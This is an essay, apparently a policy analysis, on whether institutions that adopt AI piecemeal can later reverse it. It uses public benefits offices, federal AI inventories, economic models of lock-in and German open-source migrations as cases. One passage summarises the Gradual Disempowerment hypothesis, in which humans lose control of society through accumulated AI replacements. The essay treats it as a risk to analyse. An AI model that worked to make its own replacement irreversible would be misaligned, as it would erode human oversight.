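# Can institutions that adopt AI piece by piece still back out?

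## What it would mean to back out

Public bodies and other institutions are handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly through piecemeal adoption, which means taking up AI one office and one task at a time, through local choices and without a single decision covering the whole. A benefits office, which decides whether people qualify for public money, might first let an AI system draft the letters and rulings that its caseworkers sign. Later it might let a system sort incoming claims, so that simple ones move quickly and doubtful ones go to an investigator. Eventually the system might decide the simple claims, and caseworkers would see only the rest. Each step is small and looks easy to undo, but whether the office could undo it depends on what it would be going back to.

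Nevada's employment agency has reached the step where AI drafts rulings. It is rolling out a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The agency had wanted the tool since summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says a ruling takes three hours to write by hand and five minutes to draft with AI, and gives a goal of 200 determinations a day.

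Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses AI to sort benefit claims. Since July 2020 it has run a tool that matches the medical conditions in claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, and then registers the claims. The department says the tool has processed more than 780,000 cases, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, and a human agent still makes the final decision. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes another DWP model, which gives a risk score to people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff review the claims that score above a threshold.

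Fewer offices let AI decide. A DWP minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the department automates some decisions but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The department has also backed out of letting AI decide at least once, when it rolled back the automatic suspension of Universal Credit payments by AI. Experts welcomed that change in Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*.

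### Three kinds of exit

An office that wants to back out of such an arrangement has three options, and people use the word "reversible" for all of them.

In a supplier switch, the office replaces one AI product with another while the work stays automated. It needs a rival product, a new contract and a way to transfer its data. In a system withdrawal, the office turns the AI off and goes back to older software or rules, such as sending template letters and handling claims in order of arrival. That works only if the old software still runs and somebody has kept the rules in line with current benefit law. In a return to human work, people again do the task that AI had taken over. The office needs enough caseworkers who know how to do it, supervisors who can check their work, and money for their wages.

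Each of these moves is normally harder than the one before, because each gives up more of what the AI supplied. A supplier switch leaves the office's capacity roughly unchanged. After a system withdrawal, staff have to take over the tasks the older software never did, so most withdrawals involve some return to human work. After a full return, staff have to do all the work the AI did.

The difference shows up in the exit cost, meaning everything an institution must spend or give up to make one of these moves, including time and lost service. DWP credits its medical-matching tool with saving 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases, or a little more than three minutes a case, so taking that task back would be a nuisance. Nevada's exit cost could be much larger. If the agency did reach 200 determinations a day, and each draft did save almost three hours, writing them all by hand again would take about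 580 extra hours a day, or more than 70 full-time people. The real number would be lower, since somebody has to read and correct the drafts. Even so, an agency that had let those people go could not replace them in a week.

The order may not hold early on, when the old way of working is still running alongside the new one. The Independent reported that DWP shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including Aigent, which summarised evidence for decision letters on disability payments. Ending a prototype like that is probably the easiest way to back out. If the staff have never stopped preparing the letters themselves, they can carry on doing so.

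An arrangement can later be reversible in one sense and not in another. Suppose the benefits office has let AI decide simple claims for five years. Three companies sell comparable systems, so it can change supplier within a budget cycle. But it can't readily go back to deciding those claims without AI, because it scrapped its old claims software in the second year and most of the caseworkers who handled them have retired. The opposite can also happen. DWP trained its risk-scoring model on its own records of past fraudulent claims, so no outside company could easily supply a replacement. Yet the department could stop scoring claims and choose which ones to review in some other way, provided it still had the reviewers.

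### What an exit requires

Put generally, an institution can back out if it meets six conditions:

1. It knows which AI systems it uses, and for what.
2. It notices when one of them does harm.
3. It can leave the supplier.
4. It has an older system or process to return to.
5. It has people who can do the work.
6. It is free to act, and willing to.

Switching suppliers is easier than returning to human work, largely because it requires neither an old system nor trained caseworkers. Returning to human work may require every item on the list. Any one of these conditions can also fail on its own, so an office with excellent staff and a generous contract can still be stuck because nobody has told it that anything is wrong.

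An institution doesn't automatically notice when a system is making mistakes. In 2013 Michigan began to automate its review of unemployment cases with a system called MiDAS, and within two years the state had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation. The state's Auditor General only later reviewed 22,000 of the cases marked as fraudulent and found no fraud in 93% of them. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press, 2026) recounts this history because Michigan is now bringing AI into its decisions on food aid. A caseworker who wrongly accuses somebody may hear about it from a colleague or an angry claimant. When a system makes the same mistake thousands of times, the office needs some way to bring the complaints together.

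When an institution finds a fault in an AI tool, it tends to repair the tool and leave withdrawal for later. DWP, for example, began using its algorithm for advance payments in 2021. After nearly five years, the department conceded that the tool "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and needs retraining, and figures showed that it had brought in very little money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the tool remains in use. Retraining may well be the sensible response.

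### How much AI institutions use, and who keeps count

The United States has the most detailed public record. Federal law and White House policy require civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than for 2024 and five times the number for 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 and the increase at 105%. The growth rates differ because the 105% figure starts from 1,757 uses for 2024, while the 69% figure must have started from about 2,100.

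Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the jump came from such changes, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Much of the list is also not yet in daily operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed, 314 retired and 338 outside these stages. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted, which is the sum of the pilots, the deployed systems and those 338. So between about 1,000 and 1,400 uses were fully running, and a large share of federal adoption is still at the point where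 backing out is easy.

The 314 retired uses are the closest thing in the record to a count of exits. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since stopped developing or using. If agencies kept to that definition, they dropped about 15% of the roughly 2,100 uses on the larger count for 2024. So agencies drop uses fairly often, but OMB does not ask them why they did or what took the use's place. An agency that swapped one chatbot for another could file the same entry as one that gave the work back to its staff. OMB asks whether deployed systems that might do serious harm have a fail-safe and whether people can appeal, but not what process the agency would fall back on or how many employees could still do the task.

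Agencies gave incomplete answers to the questions that OMB does ask. They labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that AI serves as the principal basis for consequential decisions or actions. Appeals are one of the main ways a benefits office learns that its system is refusing the wrong people, but agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 uses and gave no answer for 317, by AI Analytics' count. Some of those answers weren't yet due, because OMB requires them only once a system is fully deployed. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

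A count of uses is also a poor measure of how much an agency depends on them. OMB lets agencies report some common uses, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports and sorting incoming email, once for the whole organisation. The benefits office's first step could therefore be covered by a single agency-wide entry, unless the agency judged it high-impact. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

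The gaps can be plainer at state level. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that the state's inventory omits chatbots that at least seven county social services departments use to cope with rising call volumes. The inventory also leaves out the state's child and family services office, even though the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.

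Britain has no full count of the AI tools its government uses. In February 2026 Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), describes a partial substitute. Departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, and a team requesting money for one of these tools must commit to publishing its record before it receives the funds. That check applies to new spending, so it may well miss an AI feature that arrives in an update to software the department already pays for.

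The gap persisted into the autumn. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in those documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output. A single department can answer a narrower question. When a member of Parliament asked in November whether DWP used any open-weight models (models that developers release for others to download and run) from a developer based in China, the department replied within eight days that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). A government that wanted to drop one developer's models everywhere would probably have to start by asking each department whether it used them.

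### Voluntary, under pressure

Institutions choose this kind of adoption, but few do so free of pressure. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) observe that US agencies have turned to new technology because they face high caseloads with too few resources; the Social Security Administration, for example, uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to batch similar claims for review. DWP aims for better outcomes for claimants along with "productivity and efficiency", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Budgets can also encourage adoption. Government Executive (2026) reported that the White House's proposed budget for 2027 includes $130 million for automation and AI in processing veterans' claims, and the Trump administration has tied AI to cuts in the federal workforce.

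The pressure makes it harder to back out because it continues once the system is running. An office that brought in AI because it had too few caseworkers will still have too few to take the work back, and its backlog will start growing again the day it switches the system off. Its managers may find that they can't do without the system, even if they are entirely free to drop it.

For a single benefits office, this is a question of good administration. It becomes a larger question if many institutions make the same choices at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that need weakens, and so does the influence people have through voting, working and spending. On this hypothesis, humans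 could lose their hold on society without any sudden takeover, through many small replacements that reinforce one another. According to the paper, the loss could become effectively irreversible, even though people could have reversed most of the steps at the time.

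## How small reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change

A series of steps that are each easy to undo can still lead to a situation that is hard to leave, because each step may become harder to undo as people take more steps after it. An office deciding on its own step has little reason to consider this. It asks whether the AI system is likely to help and how hard it would be to go back if it doesn't. Economists can estimate the value of being able to go back.

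### What it is worth to be able to leave

Suppose the benefits office is deciding whether to let AI sort its claims. It estimates a 70% chance that the system works well, which would be worth £60,000, and a 30% chance that it works badly and costs £100,000. The office will find out which after a year. If it could never drop the system, adoption would be worth £12,000 on average (0.7 × £60,000 − 0.3 × £100,000). If it can drop the system after the year for £20,000, it loses only that amount in the bad case, and the average rises to £36,000 (0.7 × £60,000 − 0.3 × £20,000). The option to leave is therefore worth £24,000, even though the office will probably never use it.

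Those 24 points are the exit's option value, the value of being able to change course after learning more. It falls by 0.3 points for every point that the exit cost rises. It reaches zero when the exit cost is 100, because the office would then do just as well to keep the bad system. The calculation leaves out any harm during the first year and assumes that the office cares only about averages.

The option to leave can also determine whether an office adopts AI at all. If success and failure were equally likely, adoption would lose 20 points on average with no exit, but gain 20 on average if leaving lost only 20 points. A sensible office would then adopt only because it believed it could leave. If leaving turned out to lose 90 points by the time the results came in, adoption would have been a mistake from the start, with an average loss of 15 points. People who assume they can undo each step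 are therefore assuming that leaving won't become harder after they take it.

The idea of option value comes partly from arguments about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, considered decisions that destroy something for good. Because wild land can be built on later but can't be recovered once it is built on, people who may yet learn what it is worth have a reason to wait that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this reason quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment made a similar argument about firms, which can put off building a factory until they know more about demand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in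 Environmental Economics*, examines how the two ideas are related.

The benefits office could also wait. If it could learn which case it was in without adopting, perhaps by watching another office, it would adopt only in the good case and gain an average of 0.7 × 60, or 42 points, minus whatever it lost by starting a year late. Before subtracting that loss, waiting is 30 points better than adopting with no exit but only 6 points better than adopting with an exit that loses 20 points, so being able to leave at a small loss removes most of the reason to wait.

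Waiting to adopt AI helps only if an institution can learn about its effects in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they developed. If an office can find out how AI handles its own claims only by trying it, the office learns nothing by waiting. It does better to adopt AI in a way that is easy to reverse, which is a large part of the case for piecemeal adoption.

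### When one office's exit depends on the others

So far the exit cost has been fixed. Now suppose that ten benefits offices decide separately whether to automate, and that an office returning to human work can borrow trained caseworkers from offices that still work by hand. An office's exit cost is 2 points plus 1 for each other office that has automated. (These points are on a smaller scale than the ones above.) When the first office automates, its exit cost is 2. Once all ten have automated, every office has an exit cost of 11, including the first, which has done nothing new.

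When the tenth office automates, it adds 1 point to the exit cost of each of the other nine. It doesn't count those 9 points because they fall on the other offices. Economists call this an externality. The exit costs that the ten offices saw as they adopted ranged from 2 to 11 and totaled 65. Once all ten have automated, each faces an exit cost of 11, for a total of 110. Later adopters added the other 45 points to the exit costs of earlier ones, and no office considered those points when it decided to automate.

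An office is locked in when leaving a system would harm it more than staying, even though another arrangement would be better if it could start afresh. Suppose that keeping a failing system does an office 8 points of harm. While six or fewer offices have automated, leaving does at most 7 points of harm, so the office will leave. When eight have automated, leaving does 9 points of harm, so the same office will stay. The lock-in results from the offices' separate decisions to automate, and no single office's decision created it.

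If the system fails in all ten offices, no office gains by leaving alone, but the group gains if they all leave one at a time. Staying costs each office 8 points, or 80 in total. Each office that leaves retrains its staff and can then lend them to the next, so the exits cost 11, 10, 9 and so on down to 2. The total is 65, which is 15 less than staying. But every office would rather go last, since the first three to leave lose 3, 2 and 1 points and the fourth only breaks even. If a ministry paid the first three slightly more than 6 points between them and gave the fourth a token sum, it could expect the rest to follow without help. It would have to stagger the exits, because ten offices leaving at once would have nobody to borrow staff from and their exits would cost 110.

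These results assume that offices dismiss or reassign their caseworkers when they automate. If each office kept a few people doing casework, it could return to human work without borrowing staff. The results also assume that the offices rely on one another for staff. In a city full of former caseworkers, the ten offices could hire from outside, at least until those people forgot the work. Finally, the results assume that the offices decide separately, since a single manager of all ten would see the whole 110 points. The example also covers only a return to human work. Switching suppliers may well get cheaper as more offices adopt AI, because a bigger market can attract more suppliers, although suppliers may also learn to charge more to customers who can't easily leave.

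Later AI could also make it easier to leave. Better systems might halve every exit cost by training new caseworkers quickly or rebuilding the old claims software. The highest exit cost for any office would then be 5.5 points, less than the 8-point cost of staying, so no office would be stuck. The same progress might also make staying more attractive by fixing the original system's problems. An office that expects leaving to get easier has less reason to worry about adopting now, but it is betting on how quickly that happens.

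### Does lock-in to something worse really happen?

The ten offices are a small case of what economists call increasing returns, where a choice becomes more valuable the more people have already made it. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, notes that a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

The standard model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Arthur had set out the mathematics in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. An adopter gets a payoff of a + rn from a technology, where a is how well it suits that adopter, n is the number of people who have already chosen it, and r is how much each of them adds to the payoff. Half the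 adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person's preferred technology starts with a value of 10 and the other with 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead drifts back and forth at random. But if B happens to get five adopters ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead only grows. When returns keep rising in this way, one technology is certain to take over eventually, but nobody can tell beforehand which one, and it may not be the one that would have served people best. A small subsidy for the losing technology changes nothing, and one large enough to work may drive out the winner instead.

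Adopters in Arthur's model choose a technology once, when their old equipment wears out, and never try to leave it. The model explains why newcomers choose the leading technology, and the example of the ten offices covers people who have already adopted it. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton.

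The best-known example of lock-in is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the letters on his typewriter because its metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys too quickly. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were about to remove the mechanical reason for the layout. Touch typing then arrived, and people learned it on QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

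David attributes the outcome to three things: machines and skills had to match, the whole system got cheaper for its users as more people joined it, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply, while retraining a typist had become expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David adds that employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. The ten benefits offices have the same problem, because an office that trains spare caseworkers bears the whole cost while the other nine share the benefit.

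It is much less clear that QWERTY was a mistake. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, would have paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and measured a 4% advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs efficiently. A 4% gain might not justify retraining, in which case typists who stay with QWERTY are making no mistake.

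Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the theory. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three claims that people tend to confuse. An early choice may last without doing any harm. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided, or one that they leave in place even though it is still worth fixing. Only the last of these is a real failure, and they think it is rare, because anyone who can see the better arrangement has a reason to bring it about.

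They make the point with a numerical example of Arthur's, in which technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and technology B only 4, but B becomes better for everyone after more than thirty adoptions. People who know this and expect a large market would choose B from the start. They also point out that an owner of B could pay early adopters to join and recover the money later. They calculate that, with a hundred adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments and A's owner only 1,450. An early lead can also disappear, as they show with Sony's Betamax video recorder. It had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, were outselling it within months of their arrival.

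In the example of the ten offices, Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why nobody arranges a joint exit and keeps the 15 points it would save. In a private market, a company might do this by buying up the failing offices or selling them a package that included retrained staff. Public offices have no owner who can keep the gain, so a joint exit depends on a ministry noticing the problem and having the money. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for lock-in to something worse in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their criticism is a good reason to doubt that lock-in is common among firms choosing products, but a much weaker reason to doubt it among government departments.

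### When people stop checking

With AI, unlike with keyboards, the quality of the work may change as more people rely on the technology. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's formula to people deciding whether to check an AI system's output or simply accept it. The payoff from delegating is P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort that goes into them, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is the gain from doing as others do. Quality may rise with n at first, but past a threshold, n†, it falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

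More people can start delegating even after quality has begun to fall. Suppose that C is 2, r is 1, and each new delegator past the threshold lowers quality by 1. The first term drops by half a point and the second rises by one point, so delegating becomes more attractive as the work gets worse. If r were only a quarter of a point, the payoff would fall and people might stop switching to delegation. The prediction therefore depends on how the gain from conformity compares with the loss of quality. Hila doesn't estimate either, give a value for the threshold, or test the model on data. The formula also has no payoff for people who check, so it can't show when someone would go back to checking.

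Hila describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma: each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had checked. That would make backing out harder than it was for the ten offices, where the others wanted to leave once four had left. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who goes back to careful checking is always tempted to stop again, so an agreement to check lasts only if somebody enforces it. Hila suggests open discussion of standards in small groups, and rules, audits and penalties in larger institutions. In the model, the outcome can also be mixed, with a lasting minority of careful users keeping the rest from delegating everything.

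For a benefits office, the most worrying assumption is that people who delegate heavily become worse at judging the results. Such an office would become less able to tell that it should back out, while backing out became harder.

### Learning before it is too late

Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recount his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge's summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*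 that Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

A technology gets harder to control partly because other things come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. People also acquire a stake in keeping it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, describes interest groups forming around a technology and obstructing later attempts to control it. In the first example above, the office learned after one year, when leaving still cost 20. If it had learned only after five years, when leaving cost 100, the exit would have been worth nothing.

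Collingridge advised preferring decisions that let people find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Genus and Stirling stress small steps and systems of many small units, which leave more options open than a few large ones. Piecemeal adoption seems to fit this advice well, because a disappointing claims system in one office is a far smaller problem than a national system that fails everywhere at once. But Genus and Stirling also note that small changes may have large effects when they accumulate.

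Croy objects that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Similarly, an office that pays caseworkers to stay in practice doesn't know how likely it is to need them. Croy therefore proposes requiring only that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct. Some benefits offices, for instance, might keep working by hand while others automate with AI.

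Adopting a system one office at a time also lets the other offices learn from the first. Suppose the system in the first example, with its 20-point exit, will either work in all ten offices or fail in all ten. If all ten adopt at once, their expected total is 360 points. If one adopts and nine wait for the result, the expected total is 36 plus nine times 42, or 414, less what the nine lose by starting a year late. Before that loss, waiting adds 54 points because the nine offices avoid having to exit if the system fails. If exit were impossible, waiting would add 270 points. Trying a system in one office first is therefore most valuable when backing out of it everywhere would be hard.

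Left to themselves, offices may do too little of this. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology reduces uncertainty about it for everyone. A central planner would consider that shared benefit and might avoid a bad lock-in, but separate users have little reason to consider it. Each of the ten offices would like another to go first. If they tend to copy one another, however, all of them may adopt before the first has any results.

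Offices that haven't adopted AI also serve as a comparison group. If wrongful refusals rise in the offices that use AI and stay level in the others, the AI is a likely cause. If every office had automated in the same month, a change in the law or higher unemployment could explain the increase equally well. The comparison works best when offices adopt in random order, because an office that volunteers probably differs from one that holds back. It might have better managers or a worse backlog.

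A comparison of this kind can reveal harms that occur inside an office, but not those that appear only when nearly every office has automated. A shortage of trained caseworkers, for example, won't show up while enough offices still work by hand to prevent it. Those offices provide both the comparison and the spare staff, so both disappear when the last of them automates. In the ten-office example, keeping a failing system means losing 8 points, and six offices could leave at a smaller loss only if the other four had kept working by hand. Those four would give up the benefits of a system that may well work, and none of them has a reason of its own to volunteer.

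## Why suppliers become hard to leave

Switching suppliers is normally the easiest way to back out, but institutions seldom do it. The best figures are for cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. Many AI tools run on these services. Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority.

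A low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that many cloud customers think the costs of switching outweigh the benefits. It also found that the two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. If customers could leave easily, rivals would normally have competed those returns away. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so prices 5% too high would cost them about £500 million a year.

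### What holds a customer in place

The most visible obstacle is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. It affects small customers and those with a lot of stored data most, which could well include a benefits office with decades of case files. The data may also be in a form that only the old supplier's software reads properly. The computer magazine c't (2025) reported that when the German state of Schleswig-Holstein began replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a free alternative, it had trouble with objects that other programs had embedded wrongly in Office files. The state's IT chief said staff could still work with Microsoft users without much difficulty.

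Licence terms can make it expensive for an institution to take time to decide whether to stay with a supplier. In 2007, Schleswig-Holstein had until 15 March to join a new Microsoft contract along with Hamburg and Bremen, according to a paper in the records of the state's parliament, the Landtag. If it missed the deadline, it would lose both the offer and its right to upgrade 9,105 existing licences.

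The licence terms for one product can also affect which supplier a customer chooses for another. Microsoft sells programs that many organisations can't or won't give up, and it sometimes charges AWS and Google more for them than it charges its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers also can't use licences they already own on those rivals' clouds. The CMA concluded that this weakens Microsoft's main competitors. It was less concerned about contracts that commit a customer to a certain level of spending, because rivals can profitably bid against them.

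Links to other software also make a supplier hard to leave. Suppose the benefits office's claims system sends each form to an AI model, receives a category back, and passes it to the programs that schedule interviews and make payments. A new supplier's model may be equally good but use different commands and report errors differently, so someone would have to rewrite each connection. Schleswig-Holstein had this problem with ordinary office software. *Goodbye, Microsoft*, from heise online, reports that about a fifth of the state's workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Word or Excel because specialised applications relied on them.

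Security certification limits the choice further. In the United States, a cloud service generally needs authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies can use it to handle their data. Each service needs its own authorisation, so an agency generally can't switch to a cheaper rival until that rival has completed the process. The requirement protects the public's data, but it also reduces competition for suppliers that are already authorised.

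Staff habits are harder to measure. The CMA lists a lack of transferable skills among the reasons customers stay, since an engineer who knows one cloud well may be slow on another. Typists stayed with QWERTY for the same reason. A government can order its employees to switch, but they will still need time to become good at the new program.

### Cheap now, dear later

These obstacles also affect what suppliers charge. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics, explains that suppliers gain power over customers once leaving would be expensive. Suppliers know this in advance, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers.

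Suppose a benefits office needs an AI system for two years, and either of two suppliers can run it at a cost of £100,000 a year. Changing supplier would cost the office £40,000. In the second year, even if the rival offers its service for £100,000, moving would bring the office's bill to £140,000. The current supplier can therefore charge just under £140,000 and make a profit of almost £40,000. Both suppliers want that profit, so in the first year they bid against each other until one offers the system for about £60,000, a loss of about £40,000.

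The total is £200,000, exactly what the office would have paid if switching had been free. The best argument for not worrying about low entry prices is that, for a buyer who expects the later increase, the initial discount has already offset it. This depends on suppliers competing hard at the start and everyone estimating the exit cost correctly. If only one supplier has the necessary certification, it has no reason to offer the discount. If the office connects so many other programs to the system that leaving costs £70,000, the second year's price can rise to £170,000 and the total to £230,000. The manager who benefited from the low first-year price may also have left before the increase.

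Exit costs can also keep out a better supplier. Suppose the rival learns to run the system for £70,000. Switching would still cost the office £110,000 in total, so the current supplier can keep the contract by charging slightly less than that, and the rival's cheaper method goes unused.

The option of going back to human caseworkers also limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose caseworkers could do the same work for £110,000 a year, and bringing them back would cost £10,000. The supplier then can't charge more than £120,000, even though a rival's offer would have let it charge almost £140,000. Once the caseworkers have left and bringing them back would cost £100,000, that limit rises to £210,000 and no longer protects the office. An institution that can still do its own work therefore gets a better price from its supplier, even if it never returns to human work.

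### Munich and Schleswig-Holstein

Two German administrations have tried to leave Microsoft on a large scale. In 2003, Munich's council decided to move the city's computers from Windows to Linux, a free, open-source operating system whose code anyone may copy and change. The project, called LiMux, took about ten years and covered roughly 15,000 computers. The city calculated in 2012 that it had saved more than €10 million compared with staying on Microsoft. In 2017, a later council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of around €50 million. In 2020, a new governing coalition promised to prefer open-source software wherever it could.

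Munich managed a supplier switch that many people had thought impossible, then paid a good deal to undo it. The city had never fully left Windows, because some specialised programs ran on nothing else, and it still had to exchange documents with organisations that used Office. Supporters of LiMux, the city's Linux system, blamed the problems on how the city organised its IT, and some suspected that the reversal was political. Each of these explanations could be partly right. An administration that leaves a dominant supplier while others stay will keep having compatibility problems, which give each new council a reason to reconsider the switch.

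Schleswig-Holstein is attempting a bigger change. It aims to move its entire administration, with 60,000 computers, to open-source systems, according to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026). The first plans date from 2021. In its timetable (Schleswig-Holstein, 2024), the state planned to install LibreOffice at 30,000 workplaces and stop using Microsoft Office by September 2025 where possible. Microsoft was ending support for Office 2016 that autumn, so the state would have had to change something anyway. By around the end of 2025, it had converted almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration.

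Schleswig-Holstein moved its email in early October 2025, according to *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). It is changing its operating system last. heise online's *Nachfolger von Windows* (2026) reported in September that the State Chancellery in Kiel, the head of government's office, now runs largely on Linux. More than 200 employees there use it, according to the blog s3nnet's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*, which quotes heise. That is well under 1% of the number of computers the state plans to convert, so it has barely begun the operating system switch, the step that Munich reversed.

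The state's finances look good so far. The digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million on converting workplaces and developing the software. On those figures, the savings would cover the year's spending in a little over seven months. But in *Open Source*, the digital minister, Schrödter (2026), gives €15 million as the saving for 2025, so it isn't clear when the savings started. The €9 million also excludes spending before 2026 and, presumably, the hours staff lost while learning new programs.

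Those hours may be the larger burden. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, accepted that the state might have converted 80% of workplaces on paper, but said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work with them properly. Another opposition member, Bernd Buchholz, criticized the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program, OneNote. In the parliamentary question *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025), he wrote that the government had known since December 2024 that the new program lacked functions, many of them with no date for a fix. A study a year after the email change found that 49% of state employees viewed the move to open source positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). If Munich is a guide, the project's survival may depend on the employees who don't view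 it positively.

Other German states are trying to make the same move as Schleswig-Holstein, whereas Munich was mostly alone. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move more than 50,000 employees to open-source systems together with a neighbouring state, according to *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (taz, 2026). Hamburg, which wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020, is trying again and is considering the open-source office suite openDesk, according to *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft* (Mehammer, 2026). As with the ten benefits offices, each departure could make the next one cheaper, because states can share the cost of missing functions and fewer of the people they write to will insist on Word.

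### What is different about AI

An AI model looks much easier to replace than an office suite. Most language models accept and return ordinary text, so a programmer can often send the same request to a different company's model by changing a few lines of code. Companies also withdraw old versions of their models, so customers have to make a small switch every year or two even if they keep the same supplier. Handling those updates carefully gives an office practice for changing suppliers.

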